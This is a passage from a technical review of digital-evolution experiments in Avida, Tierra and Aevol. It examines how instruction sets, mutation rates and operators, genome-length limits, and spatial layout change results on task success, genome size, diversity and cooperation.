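Two of the environments rewarded organisms for performing the nine standard tasks, with unlimited resources in Logic-9 and limited resources in Limited-9. Logic-77 rewarded the 77 logic functions, and another environment rewarded outputting the Fibonacci numbers. The others rewarded outputting any of twelve fixed numbers, sorting ten numbers, or following a marked path.

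Bryson and Ofria changed the instruction set in six steps, each building on a set chosen in the previous step. The table gives the chosen sets' results in Logic-77, where the differences were largest.

| Step | Sets tested | Task success of the chosen set in Logic-77 |
|---|---|---|
| Default set | – | 0.176 |
| Let several no-operation instructions modify one instruction | 1 | 0.505 |
| Add registers | 7 | 0.563 |
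| Add explicit labels for places in the genome | 7 | 0.559 |
| Split the input/output instruction in two | 1 | 0.678 |
| Add ways to search and jump | 3 | 0.626 |
| Add conditional instructions | 6 | 0.549 |

The first step produced most of the improvement. By default, the "add" instruction adds the numbers in registers B and C and puts the result in B, and a no-operation instruction placed after it can change this in only one way. The first step let programs put several no-operation instructions after "add" to specify all three registers. Splitting input from output also helped in most environments, although it eliminated the little success populations had had at sorting. Together, the last two steps lowered performance on Logic-77, but the conditional instructions helped in some other environments.

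Seventeen of the 25 instruction sets had extra registers, labels or search instructions, and Bryson and Ofria saw no trend among them. They found this especially surprising for registers, since going from 3 to 16 registers made the instruction set 50 percent larger.

The instruction sets that showed no trend across environments still had effects within them. When explicit labels replaced the older way of marking places, task success fell from 0.505 to 0.389 in Logic-77 but rose from 0.278 to 0.380 in the Fibonacci environment. Both effects are sizable, but they nearly cancel out when averaged. With 12 registers instead of 3, task success at outputting the twelve fixed numbers fell from 0.147 to 0.078, so the average organism produced about one of them instead of nearly two. Bryson and Ofria don't count this drop among the substantial differences.

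Some of the other differences are probably noise. Bryson and Ofria tested the set with six registers twice in Logic-77, with 200 populations each time, and got medians of 0.563 and 0.505. In the sorting environment, every set with extra registers did significantly worse than the control. But the control populations did much better than an earlier batch with the same instruction set, so they may have done unusually well.

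Bryson and Ofria also acknowledge that they chose changes they expected to help, so it is less surprising that none was harmful in every case.

### Deliberately bad instructions

Bryson and Ofria also added instructions that no designer would want, to see how much damage a poor choice could do. One killed any organism that executed it. Another reduced an organism's merit by 0.3, 1 or 3 percent at each execution, depending on the version. A third did nothing, and they added it in 1, 3, 10 or 30 copies, with more copies making mutations more likely to produce it. They tested each of the eight resulting instruction sets in the same seven environments, again with 200 populations per combination.

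Neither the lethal instruction nor any version of the poisonous one made a significant difference in any environment. The researchers had expected the mildest poison to do the most harm in the long run, because it might get into genomes and accumulate, but it didn't.

This result is less surprising given how rarely the bad instruction appears. It is one of 27, so fewer than 4 percent of random substitutions produce it. Many other substitutions are also harmful, and selection removes the organisms that carry them. Being lethal doesn't make the instruction appear more often, so it adds only slightly to these losses.

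Large numbers of useless instructions did more harm. With 30 copies of a useless instruction in the set, more than half of all substitutions produced it, and the chance of getting a particular useful instruction fell from 1 in 26 to 1 in 56. An improvement that needed two specific substitutions would therefore appear about 4.6 times less often. Organisms performed about one fewer task in Logic-9, and about 9 functions instead of 16 in Logic-77. In the Fibonacci environment, they output about four correct numbers instead of six or seven, but fitness was still rising when the runs ended. Bryson took this as a sign that the useless instructions slowed evolution without stopping it, but he didn't include these instruction sets in his longer runs.

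A useless instruction can even help if the environment changes. Bryson took the most common genotype from each Fibonacci population and let it evolve in Logic-9 for 10,000 updates. Genotypes that had evolved with 30 copies of the useless instruction reached a median fitness about 1.7 times as high as those from the default set. They kept their diluted instruction set after the move, which should have been a disadvantage, so their higher fitness probably came from how their genomes were organized. Bryson suggests that the useless instructions had kept different functions from becoming too tightly intertwined. When genotypes moved from Logic-9 to Fibonacci instead, the default set did better, but only by about 5 percent.

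### How far the claim of robustness holds

In Bryson and Ofria's Logic-77 results, the final design roughly tripled median task success, from 0.185 to 0.549. It also raised the base-2 logarithm of median fitness from 13.5 to 41.3, which is about a 230 million-fold increase in median fitness.

These two numbers describe almost the same change. A task success of 0.185 means that the average organism performs about 14 of the 77 functions, and 0.549 means about 42. Each function doubles merit, so 28 more functions multiply it by 2^28, or about 270 million. The size of the fitness gain depends on how the environment rewards tasks. If each function raised merit by 10 percent instead, the gain would be about 14-fold. Task success is therefore the better measure for comparing instruction sets, and it still shows a large effect.

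The environment matters just as much. Bryson extended the comparison to 500,000 updates for six instruction sets in four environments, with 50 populations for each combination. The table shows median task success for the default set and the final design.

| Environment | Default, 100,000 updates | Final, 100,000 updates | Default, 500,000 updates | Final, 500,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic-9 | 0.834 | 0.945 | 0.936 | 0.958 |
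| Limited-9 | 0.908 | 0.941 | 0.920 | 0.954 |
| Logic-77 | 0.185 | 0.549 | 0.418 | 0.753 |
| Fibonacci | 0.202 | 0.459 | 0.301 | 0.505 |

In Logic-9 and Limited-9, populations with the default set already performed most of the tasks, so there was little room for improvement with a better instruction set. In the sorting and path-following environments, success stayed below 1 percent with either set, perhaps because the tasks were too hard for both. Environments like these make evolution look robust to changes in the instruction set even when it isn't. Logic-9 is Avida's default environment and was used in most earlier experiments, so a researcher who tested a new instruction set only there could easily miss a large effect.

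Longer runs closed the gap in Logic-9 almost completely, and fitness there was slightly higher with the default set. In Logic-77, the final design's advantage fell from threefold to 1.8-fold, but the absolute difference shrank only from 28 functions to about 26. After five times as many updates, populations with the default set still hadn't reached the level the final design reached in the short runs.

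Longer runs can also reveal differences that short ones miss. In Logic-77, populations with three registers and populations with six did about equally well after 100,000 updates. After 500,000, median task success was 0.558 with three registers and 0.734 with six. At least half of the functions were performed by 30 of the 50 populations with three registers and 39 of the 50 with six. The difference in those counts could be due to chance, but it is a reason not to assume that the extra registers have no effect.

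The claim of robustness is better supported among the later designs. The six-register set and those built on it, four in all, ended between 0.714 and 0.753 in Logic-77, although they differed in labels, searches, input and output, and conditional instructions.

An instruction set can look slower because it lets more populations succeed, since additional populations that succeed late raise the median time. Bryson recorded how long populations took to reach half of the maximum task success, and the medians include only those that reached it. In the Fibonacci environment, 18 of 50 populations reached it using the set with extra search instructions, in a median of 16,500 updates. With the final design, 26 of 50 reached it, in a median of 93,950 updates.

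All the sets that Bryson and Ofria tested are also similar to one another. In each, a processor executes machine instructions in order, with registers, stacks and no-operation instructions that modify their neighbors. Most of the changes, including all the deliberately bad ones, added instructions without changing existing ones. Selection can usually keep an unhelpful addition out of the genome, so robustness to additions is the easiest kind to achieve. Large effects were more common when a change altered how existing instructions worked, as with the rule for modifying instructions in 2013 and the rule for matching templates in 2002. The two languages that differed most from Avida's usual design, Redcode and the set without no-operation instructions, were also the ones in which populations adapted poorly or not at all.

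## Changing the mutation operators and the limits on genome length

Mutations can only produce commands in the instruction set, and the mutation operators determine how a genome can change in one step, including whether it can grow or shrink. The operators directly affect results about genome size. They also affect results about complexity, since an organism needs room in its genome for the code that performs its tasks.

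### When mutations happen

Some mutations happen while an organism copies its genome. In Tierra, Ray usually set these copying errors to flip one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. In Avida, they replace one instruction with another. Avida makes insertions and deletions when the organism divides, and by default adds or removes one instruction at a time. Both platforms can also mutate an organism at a random moment in its life, as cosmic rays do. An organism with faulty copying code can also produce offspring that differ from it even when the platform introduces no errors. Bryson calls these changes implicit mutations and the genotypes that produce them unstable.

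Tierra also executes instructions imperfectly. For example, an instruction that adds one occasionally adds two or zero. These errors don't change the organism's own genome, but one that occurs while it measures or copies itself can alter its offspring.

Mutation rates are easy to misread because platforms count them in different units. In a full Tierra soup, copying errors and random flips contribute about equally to mutations in living genomes, although Ray describes copying errors as more frequent. There are around 900 births per million executed instructions, and in that time organisms copy about 72,000 instructions and make 29 to 72 copying errors. Random flips occur once per 10,000 executed instructions, or 100 times in the same period. About half of them hit a living genome, because 375 organisms of 80 instructions fill half the soup.

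### How Tierra's genomes change length

A bit flip doesn't change the length of the Tierra genome it hits, because it only replaces one instruction with another. The offspring's length changes when the new instruction makes the organism measure its own size incorrectly. This can happen at many points in the ancestor's genome, since 48 of its 80 instructions belong to templates. One in five flips in a template changes its pattern, so a search may end in the wrong place. The other four turn a no-operation instruction into another command, which shortens or destroys the template. Tierra's first parasite was 45 instructions long because of a changed pattern.

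Organisms' errors in measuring themselves can't explain every change in genome length. The 51-instruction parasite that overcame the hosts' immunity descended in one step from the 45-instruction parasite, with seven instructions of unknown origin in place of one. Parasites could have caused such an insertion by scrambling genomes. At the most chaotic times in Ray's long runs, no organism produced offspring that were even the same length as itself.

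Tierra's mutation rates do not fully describe its variation, because much of the variation in genome length comes from the organisms' own code. The amount of that variation can therefore change as the organisms evolve.

### Whole-genome duplication in Avida

Avida's organisms can also change length through their own copying. Lehman, Clune and colleagues report in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) that reviewers of an Avida study noticed its populations fell into two groups by genome length. One group had about 50 instructions, like the ancestor, and the other had about 100. Few populations would have had the average length across both groups.

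The ancestor's copy loop copies one instruction, checks whether it was the last in the genome and, if not, repeats. In some organisms, a mutation added a second copy instruction to the loop, so the check came only after every two instructions. This does no harm if the genome has an even number of instructions. With 51 instructions, however, the 26th round copies the last instruction and then the first one again, so the check misses the end. The next round starts at the second instruction, and the 51st round ends exactly on the last one. By then the organism has copied its whole genome twice, giving the offspring 102 instructions. Since 102 is even, the offspring's own check finds the end the first time, and later generations keep the doubled length.

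The doubling also depends on Avida's limit on changes in length. By default, an offspring can be up to twice as long as its parent, which is just enough for a doubling. *Evolution of Genome Size in Asexual Digital Organisms* (Gupta, LaBar and colleagues, 2016) used a limit of 10 percent, which would have prevented the doubling. An option that sterilizes unstable genotypes would also have prevented it.

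Lehman and colleagues count this as convergence with biology. The outcome resembles genome duplication in nature, and nobody wrote an operator for it. But it came from a check that ran after every second instruction, so we can infer little from it about how often genomes double elsewhere.

### Varying the rate and the mix of mutations

Bryson tested mutation operators in the same seven environments that he and Ofria had used to test instruction sets. Each treatment had 50 populations, and each run lasted 500,000 updates. He first varied the mutation rate from 0.01 to 3 mutations per offspring, calculated for the ancestor's length of 100 instructions. The table shows median task success in five of the environments.

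| Environment | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic-9 | 0.555 | 0.871 | 0.947 | 0.876 | 0.687 |
| Logic-77 | 0.078 | 0.177 | 0.370 | 0.512 | 0.508 |
| Limited-9 | 0.630 | 0.970 | 0.931 | 0.845 | 0.729 |
| Fibonacci | 0.094 | 0.184 | 0.307 | 0.423 | 0.350 |
| Twelve fixed numbers | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.151 | 0.122 | 0.000 |

The best mutation rate differed tenfold between environments, from 0.1 in Limited-9 to 1 in Logic-77. Success in sorting and path-following was highest at 0.3, but was still about 1 percent or less. In Logic-77, raising the rate from 0.1 to 1 increased the average number of functions per organism from about 14 to about 39. The full redesign of the instruction set had produced a similar gain in shorter runs.

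In Limited-9, fitness was highest at a rate of 3, where task success was fairly low, probably because fewer organisms shared each resource pool.

Bryson then held the rate at 0.3 and varied the ratio of insertions and deletions to substitutions. Avida's default is 2:5, which he says was originally an arbitrary choice.

| Insertions and deletions : substitutions | Logic-9 | Logic-77 | Limited-9 | Fibonacci | Twelve fixed numbers |
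|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutions only | 0.772 | 0.167 | 0.938 | 0.125 | 0.158 |
| 1:5 | 0.874 | 0.388 | 0.954 | 0.209 | 0.156 |
| 2:5 (default) | 0.869 | 0.518 | 0.817 | 0.425 | 0.115 |
| 1:1 | 0.949 | 0.450 | 0.944 | 0.298 | 0.153 |
| 5:2 | 0.944 | 0.379 | 0.926 | 0.310 | 0.151 |
| 5:1 | 0.936 | 0.387 | 0.924 | 0.289 | 0.152 |
| Insertions and deletions only | 0.931 | 0.346 | 0.917 | 0.353 | 0.150 |

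Populations whose only mutations were substitutions did much worse in Logic-77 and Fibonacci, and somewhat worse in Logic-9. Their genomes could change length only through faulty copying, as in Tierra. Removing substitutions did little harm, probably because a deletion and an insertion can together replace an instruction.

The results for the default ratio should lie between those for 1:5 and 1:1, but in all five columns they lie outside that range. Bryson describes this as a trade-off between environments. However, the five values nearly match those in the first table for a rate of 1 mutation per offspring. The simplest explanation is that the runs with the default ratio had a higher mutation rate than the others, and that the ratio itself made little difference. Repeating these runs while counting the mutations would show whether this is correct.

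Bryson's control runs show how large a difference between treatments has to be to mean much. He ran eight batches of 50 populations with the same settings, as controls for different treatments. The batches' median task success ranged from 0.362 to 0.470 in Logic-77 and from 0.237 to 0.305 in Fibonacci.

### Timing, duplications and unstable genotypes

Applying substitutions during copying rather than at division made little difference. Bryson reports that moving insertions and deletions into copying made results worse in many environments. But when all mutations happened during copying, median task success rose to 0.528 in Logic-77 and 0.446 in Fibonacci, both above the range of the controls. A higher mutation rate has the same pattern of effects, so these runs may have had more mutations in practice.

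Random mutations during an organism's life, which can damage it while it is still running, lowered median task success in all seven environments. In the Fibonacci environment, it fell from 0.305 to 0.182. In another test, Avida mutated the parent as well as the offspring at division. This worsened results in four environments, but the difference disappeared when Bryson halved the mutation rate to keep the total per generation the same.

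Biologists regard gene duplication as an important source of new functions, because one copy can change while the other keeps working. Bryson tested this idea with a mutation operator that deletes or inserts whole stretches of code. Different treatments inserted a copy of neighboring code, the same code in random order, random instructions or blank filler. In Logic-77, task success rose from 0.391 to 0.503 with copied code and to 0.492 with scrambled copies, but was 0.391 with random instructions and 0.389 with filler.

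Scrambling destroys any working function in the copied code, so duplicated functions can't explain the improvement. Extra length can't explain it either, because random code and filler add just as much length. Copied and scrambled code contain the same mix of instructions, and an evolved genome is probably rich in useful ones. With long insertions, however, success at sorting fell to zero. In Logic-9, the lower end of the range that Bryson reports for copied code fell from 0.643 to zero, so some populations seem to have failed completely.

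Sterilizing unstable genotypes gives the experimenter full control over mutation, but it also makes some harmless or useful mutations lethal. Sterilization had no substantial effect in six environments, but in Logic-77, task success fell 44 percent, from 0.470 to 0.262. That control batch happened to be the best of the eight, and the drop is about a third when measured against a typical one. Since 0.262 is far below every control, faulty copying seems to help evolution in that environment.

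### When useless code protects and when it harms

How long genomes become depends partly on the disadvantage of carrying code that does nothing. Such code takes time to copy, and it can also make mutations more or less harmful, depending on how the platform applies them. The table shows this for an invented organism with 50 essential instructions and either 50 or 150 useless ones.

| Mutation rule | 100 instructions in total | 200 instructions in total |
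|---|---|---|
| One substitution per offspring | Hits essential code in 50% of offspring | Hits essential code in 25% of offspring |
| Each instruction changes with a probability of 1% | 0.5 essential instructions change on average | 0.5 essential instructions change on average |
| A deletion starts at each instruction with a probability of 0.01%, and removes half the genome on average | Removes any given essential instruction in 0.5% of offspring | Removes any given essential instruction in 1% of offspring |

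If every offspring gets a fixed number of substitutions, useless code protects useful code by absorbing some of them. If each instruction mutates at a fixed rate, useless code has no such effect. If large deletions occur, useless code puts useful code at greater risk, because it adds places where a deletion can start and extend into useful code.

The shielding effect is also known in genetic programming. Lehman and colleagues describe how evolved programs fill up with junk code, which makes random changes less likely to alter important code.

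By default, Avida applies substitutions at a fixed rate per copied instruction, and insertions and deletions at a fixed rate per genome. When Bryson applied all three at a fixed rate per genome, task success in Logic-77 fell from 0.390 to about 0.25. The rate per instruction fell as genomes grew, and low rates work poorly in Logic-77. Task success rose slightly in Limited-9, where low rates work better, and did not differ significantly in the other five environments.

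Ofria and colleagues give a formula for the second rule in their work on selective pressures. Suppose each copied instruction mutates with probability R, the genome has ℓ instructions, and its mutational robustness is ν. The share of offspring without a harmful mutation is (1 − R + νR)^ℓ, or about e^(−Rℓ(1−ν)). The product ℓ(1 − ν) is roughly the number of essential instructions. Adding useless code raises both ℓ and ν but leaves this product unchanged. With 50 essential instructions and R = 0.75 percent, the rate in most of their experiments, 69 percent of offspring have no harmful mutation whether the genome has 100 instructions or 200.

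According to the formula, selection should favor robust genomes, and more strongly at higher mutation rates. To test this, Ofria and colleagues fixed genome length at 100 instructions and ran 100 populations at each of three mutation rates (0.5, 1 and 1.5 percent). Robustness was higher at higher rates, as they expected, but it declined slowly at all three because useful code gradually filled the genomes.

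### What makes Avida's genomes grow

Gupta and colleagues measured how the mutation rate affects length when genomes are free to grow. They ran 100 populations at each of six rates, from 0.0025 to 0.1 mutations per instruction, for 200,000 generations. All started from an ancestor of 20 instructions. Populations with higher rates evolved shorter genomes (rank correlation −0.72) and performed fewer tasks. In 40 further runs, they switched the rate halfway through, either from the lowest to the highest or from the highest to the lowest. Long genomes then shrank and short ones grew, which is strong evidence that the mutation rate caused the difference in length.

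In these experiments, an insertion duplicated a stretch of the genome. In 87 percent of cases where a new task evolved, at least one insertion had occurred in the previous 20 ancestors, while at least one deletion had occurred in 60 percent. Insertions were only 13 percent more common than deletions in the lineages at the lowest rate, so their greater frequency alone probably doesn't explain the difference. Gupta and colleagues conclude that genomes grow first, and the extra code then evolves to perform new tasks. Bryson's comparison of copied code with blank filler suggests that an insertion's content matters as well as the space it adds.

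A high mutation rate did not always keep genomes short. In one case, the average number of mutations per offspring reached 24.85. Since the rate was never above 0.1 per instruction, that genome must have had at least 248 instructions, more than 12 times the ancestor's length. This is possible if most of the genome was useless code, where substitutions do no harm. Insertions and deletions occurred at a fixed rate of 0.05 per generation, so they were no more frequent in longer genomes.

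### Large rearrangements in Aevol

On Aevol, a platform for studying the evolution of bacterial genomes, useless code makes harmful mutations more likely. *In silico experimental evolution* describes Aevol's genomes as circular strings of 0s and 1s in which noncoding stretches separate the genes. The software copies Aevol's individuals, whereas digital organisms in the usual sense copy themselves. It translates each individual's genes into mathematical functions, adds these up and calculates fitness from how closely the sum matches a target. Individuals therefore don't spend extra time copying a long genome.

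*Innovation in viruses* (Banse, Elena and Beslon, 2024) lists seven kinds of mutation in Aevol. The three small ones are substitutions, and insertions and deletions of up to six positions. The other four are large rearrangements, which duplicate, delete, move or reverse a stretch of the genome. Large duplications and deletions can start at any position and be any size up to the whole genome. This is the third rule in the table of invented cases.

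Aevol's developers built it to study the order of genes. Lehman and colleagues recount that one developer mentioned to a colleague, as a trivial finding, that both the coding and noncoding parts of genomes were smaller at higher mutation rates. Theory had predicted this only for the coding part. *A Model for Genome Size Evolution* explains the difference mathematically. If all mutations are local, only the coding part has a maximum size. If large duplications and deletions also occur, noncoding DNA endangers the genes around it by providing more breakpoints, so its size has a limit too.

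In *Genome Streamlining*, Luiselli, Rouzaud-Cornabas and colleagues (2024) varied the mutation rate and the population size. They started from five lineages that had evolved for 10 million generations. The genomes averaged about 14,000 positions, 69 percent of them coding. Ten populations from each lineage then evolved for another 2 million generations under each new setting.

Multiplying the mutation rate by 4 raised the coding share to about 80 percent, and multiplying it by 16 raised it to about 88 percent. Increasing the population size by the same factors produced almost the same shares. But higher mutation rates shrank both the coding and noncoding parts of the genome, while larger populations shrank only the noncoding part, a difference that the coding share alone does not show.

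At the original mutation rate, 92 percent of offspring had the same fitness as their parent. At 16 times that rate, the share fell to 26 percent. The lineages that survived were those that quickly shortened their genomes, even though they lost fitness at first. Larger populations also evolved shorter genomes, but for a different reason, which is that selection is more effective in them and can favor genomes that are only slightly safer to copy. When Luiselli and colleagues compared the types of mutation across population sizes, large rearrangements accounted for the changes in how safely genomes could be copied, while small mutations had no significant effect.

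Large duplications can also affect the pace of evolution. Banse and colleagues ran 900 populations with virus-like genomes in a constant environment. Most gained almost no fitness, but a few improved in short bursts, and duplications triggered the strongest bursts. The mutation operators can therefore affect whether evolution looks gradual or sudden, as the CPU rule and the instruction set seemed to in Tierra.

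### Claims that survive a change of operator

The claim that higher mutation rates lead to shorter genomes has good support. It held in both Avida and Aevol, although the two platforms have different mutation operators and only Avida makes organisms spend time on copying. It also held in Aevol when Luiselli and colleagues made duplications twice as common as large deletions, or the reverse. The length at which genomes settle is much less general, since it averaged 16,350 positions with more duplications and 11,623 with more deletions.

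Drake's rule is the stronger claim that genome length in microbes is inversely proportional to the mutation rate, so that the number of mutations per genome stays constant. Lehman and colleagues report that Aevol reproduced this rule without being designed to. In Avida, however, Gupta and colleagues found that mutations per genome ranged from 0.13 to 24.85. Aevol's large rearrangements probably explain much of the difference, because they limit useless code as well as genes. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Avida's populations at the lowest mutation rate were still evolving when the runs ended.

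Whether complexity requires growing genomes depends more on the setup. Ofria and colleagues' populations accumulated useful code with genomes fixed at 100 instructions. Bryson's populations could still perform about seven of the nine tasks in Logic-9 when substitutions were the only mutations allowed. An ancestor of 100 instructions already has considerable room for the code to perform nine tasks, whereas Gupta and colleagues' ancestor of 20 had very little. In Logic-77, which rewards many more functions, allowing only substitutions cut task success by more than half.

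Results about mutational robustness may carry over from one kind of small mutation to another. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (2026) cites Martin and Ahnert's finding that RNA molecules that tolerated substitutions well also tended to tolerate insertions and deletions. Aevol's results suggest that this may not hold for large rearrangements, because a deletion that removes several genes can start in a stretch of useless code that is harmless under small mutations.

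## Changing who competes with whom in space

Even a useful mutation affects a population only if it spreads. How fast it spreads depends on where offspring are placed and which organisms they replace. Experimenters can change these rules without changing the instruction set, rewards or mutation operators.

### Local code, local births and mixed worlds

Tierra's organisms share a single line of memory and can run each other's code only within the search limit. But the reaper uses one queue for the whole soup to decide which organisms die. Adami and Brown (1994), in *Evolutionary Learning in the 2D Artificial Life System "Avida"*, point out that a discovery anywhere in Tierra can therefore drive out genotypes everywhere almost at once.

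Avida's designers meant it to slow this down. Its grid wraps around at the edges, so no cell lies on a border, and a newborn goes into a cell next to its parent. In Avida's other standard layout, the well-mixed world, a newborn can land in any cell. C G and colleagues let their replicators compete on a grid, where the newborn could also land in its parent's own cell. Chow and colleagues' work on coexisting species and Zaman and colleagues' work on parasites both used a well-mixed world. Two Avida papers can therefore report different results because of the layout alone.

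### How fast a better genome takes over

Suppose a world holds 3,600 organisms and one of them acquires a mutation that lets it reproduce 10 percent faster. Suppose also that its descendants don't die out by chance in the first few generations, although most such lineages do. One generation here is the time an organism without the mutation needs to reproduce.

In a well-mixed world, the number of mutants grows by about 10 percent per generation while they are rare. They reach half the population after ln(3600)/0.1, or about 82 generations. The old type then shrinks at the same rate and lasts about another 82 generations, so the whole takeover takes roughly 164.

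On a 60 by 60 grid, the mutants form a patch. Those in the middle mostly replace copies of themselves, which gains them nothing, and only those near the edge win new cells. The patch's radius therefore grows at a steady speed, which Chu and Adami, in *Propagation of Information in Populations of Self-Replicating Code*, calculated for a variant of Avida called sanda. Of a parent's eight neighboring cells, three lie ahead in any given direction, three lie behind and two are level with it. If newborns replace the oldest neighbor, this gives a speed of

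v = 2 √(3/8 × f × (f − g)),

where f is the mutant's reproduction rate and g is the old type's. With f = 1.1 and g = 1, the edge advances 0.41 cells per generation. Chu and Adami checked the formula by placing single fitter organisms in uniform populations, with advantages from about 11 percent upward, and the measured speeds followed it closely.

The farthest cell on the grid is 42 cells away, so the first mutants get there after a little over 100 generations. This isn't directly comparable to the well-mixed world's 164 generations, because many organisms of the old type are still alive behind the advancing edge. Complete takeover should take longer on the grid, since so many mutant offspring replace other mutants instead of the old type, but the delay may be modest in a world this small.

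The difference is much larger in bigger populations. With 360,000 organisms, takeover in a well-mixed world takes 256 generations, because the time grows with the logarithm of the population. On a 600 by 600 grid, the farthest cell is ten times as far away as before, and the first mutants need over 1,000 generations just to reach it.

If newborns replace a random neighbor instead of the oldest, Chu and Adami's formula gives half the speed, because many organisms die before they reproduce. These early deaths would also slow a takeover in a well-mixed world, so a comparison of layouts has to keep the replacement rule fixed.

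### Diversity and competing mutations

While one beneficial mutation is still spreading, another can appear elsewhere. Digital organisms usually don't exchange genes, so the two lineages compete when they meet, and the losing lineage's improvement is lost unless it arises again in the winning one. On the 60 by 60 grid, the edge of the mutant's territory takes 74 generations to cross half the grid's side. If improvements of this kind appear more than once every 74 generations, the population never settles on one type before the next starts spreading. Chu and Adami derive a general version of this condition. A large enough grid always meets it, and its regions then evolve more or less separately.

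A grid also narrows the difference in how fast large and small improvements spread. In a well-mixed world, a mutant with a 40 percent advantage takes over four times as fast as one with a 10 percent advantage, but on a grid the edge of its territory advances only about 2.3 times as fast.

These delays can lower the fitness a population reaches. *Temporal and dimensional effects in evolutionary graph theory* compares a population on a square lattice with one in which every individual neighbors every other. When new mutations arrived before old ones had finished spreading, the fully connected population settled at a higher fitness than the lattice population, with or without sexual reproduction.

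Adami and Brown expected Avida's grid to preserve diversity, and looked for evidence in how long genotypes survived. Genotypes that lasted ten times as long were about 40 times as rare in Tierra but only about 14 times as rare in Avida, so old genotypes made up a larger share in Avida. Adami and Brown attribute this difference to Avida's local births. But the two platforms also differ in how organisms die and get CPU time, and the researchers used different thresholds for recording genotypes, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the layout.

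Moreno, Rodriguez-Papa and Dolson (2024), in *Ecology, Spatial Structure, and Selection Pressure Induce Strong Signatures in Phylogenetic Structure*, changed only the spatial layout of Avida populations. They ran 30 populations of 3,600 organisms on a grid and 30 in a well-mixed world, for about 20,000 generations, and recorded every organism's ancestry. Two of the four measures they used to summarize each family tree rose strongly on the grid, including one for how long the living lineages had been separate. The other two did not change significantly. The same two measures also rose in a much simpler model, with 32,768 individuals on a ring of 1,024 islands.

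This is better evidence that local births keep lineages apart, but it depends on which unit the tree tracks. When Moreno and colleagues tracked genotypes instead of individual organisms, several effects changed sign, and many of those involved the layout. A study that reports more or less diversity on a grid therefore has to state which unit it counted.

The grid can also make other causes of diversity harder to detect. In the well-mixed world, giving each of four tasks its own limited resource clearly changed the shape of the family trees. On the grid, Moreno and colleagues detected no significant effect from the same change, though they still detected one when there were 28 separate resources.

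### Harmful steps on the way to complex tasks

Slow takeover is a disadvantage when every improvement leads toward the same best genome, but it can help when the fitness landscape is rugged, meaning that some good combinations of mutations can be reached only through worse ones. In a well-mixed world, the first decent solution tends to take over before a better one evolves. On a grid, different solutions can persist longer in distant regions, and a lineage that carries a harmful mutation has more time to acquire a second mutation that makes the first useful. This could matter for tasks such as EQU, which one population in an experiment by Lenski and his coauthors reached through a harmful mutation.

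The biologist Joshua Nahum studied the trade-off in a digital model and then in *E. coli* divided into 96 subpopulations. In some populations, migrants could move only to neighboring subpopulations, while in others they could move to any subpopulation. Populations with local migration adapted more slowly at first but ended up fitter, as expected on a rugged fitness landscape.

*Environmental connectivity influences long-term evolutionary outcomes* (2025) tests more layouts by placing populations on different graphs, which are networks whose links determine who can replace whom. In simple models, the more restrictive graphs generally slowed adaptation when fitness could rise steadily, but they could help populations cross valleys of low fitness. In experiments with digital organisms, some graphs favored small genomes that copied themselves quickly, while others favored organisms that performed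 more complex tasks, even though the rewards were the same.

### Stealing and cooperation

Spatial layout plays a large role in theories of cooperation. If organisms meet at random, cheaters meet cooperators as often as cooperators do, but if offspring stay close to their parents, cooperators mostly meet other cooperators, often their relatives.

Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Tapes Together Strong* with 16,384 short programs that started as random bytes. In each round, every program receives 24 units of energy and is paired with another, either at random or with one of its four neighbors on a grid. Executing an instruction uses one unit, and a program reproduces by writing its own code over its partner's. One instruction steals energy from the partner, but 20 percent of the stolen energy is lost. Jha and colleagues call a program cooperative if it doesn't steal, although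 it still overwrites its partner.

Stealing stayed limited whether or not pairing was local. In a test without mutation, thieves never made up more than about 20 percent of the population in either layout. Jha and colleagues suggest this is because thieves use up the energy they need to copy themselves. If so, this modest kind of cooperation doesn't need a grid.

When the researchers made the stealing instruction easier to evolve in well-mixed populations, however, the average share of thieves ranged from 7.5 to 31 percent, depending on how much each theft took. Stealing also spread through much of the population in a further experiment on a grid, where each theft took a fixed amount and the richer program always ran first.

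The layout had clearer effects on the programs themselves. When all programs received equal energy, replicators on the grid were more complex by almost three standard deviations on a measure of structure in their code. In another experiment, programs could gain energy by adding their own number to a constant or to their partner's number. A joint solution gave both partners energy, but a program could gain more by solving its own problem after its partner had solved the joint one. Programs evolved to solve the joint problem more often than their own, and joint solutions were more common on the grid.

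How much the layout matters also depends on which program's energy is used to execute an instruction. Normally, it is the energy of the program that executes it. In a variant without stealing, it was instead the energy of the program whose memory the instruction accessed, so a program could reproduce using its partner's energy by running code in its partner's memory. Replicators from this variant could later invade a soup of random code only if they had evolved on a grid or with very little energy. Replicators that had evolved under the normal rule could invade the soup regardless of the layout they had evolved in.

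Self-sacrifice seems more likely to depend on offspring being born near their parents. Vostinar, Goldsby and Ofria (2019), in *Suicidal selection*, found that Avida organisms can evolve to kill themselves when this benefits their relatives. In these experiments, each offspring went into one of the eight cells around its parent, so an organism's neighbors were often its kin. In a well-mixed world, the same benefit would go mostly to unrelated organisms, and the behavior should be much harder to evolve. Repeating the experiment in a well-mixed world would test this.

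### Parasites without neighbors

The evidence on parasites in Avida comes mainly from Zaman and colleagues' well-mixed world. On a grid, a parasite would mostly meet relatives of the host it came from. It might kill off a patch of susceptible hosts and disappear with them, or survive by moving slowly from patch to patch. Either could change how often parasites persist, and so how strongly they push hosts toward complex tasks. The claim that parasites make hosts more complex therefore needs to be tested on a grid too.

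### Resources in different places

Spatial layout matters more when conditions differ from place to place. Adami proposed dividing an Avida grid into three regions, each with a resource that rewards a different task, and predicted that a different specialist would evolve in each. Specialists would be much harder to evolve in a well-mixed world, because with three equal regions, two out of three offspring would land where their parent's task isn't rewarded.

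Adami also suggested having each task convert its resource into the one used by the next task, in a cycle. He predicted that either a generalist that performed all three tasks would evolve, or specialists would gather where the regions meet and live on each other's products. Jha and colleagues cite later work by Dolson, Pérez and others, which found that resources varying from place to place increased both diversity and the potential to evolve further.

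Their own experiment compared the layouts directly, with some locations supplying much more energy than others. On the grid, efficient replicators appeared first in the rich areas and later spread into the poor ones. Well-mixed populations remained simple and ended with far less energy, a difference of about nine standard deviations. A researcher who supplied energy evenly would have concluded that both layouts could support a healthy population.

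### Where the effect of layout reverses

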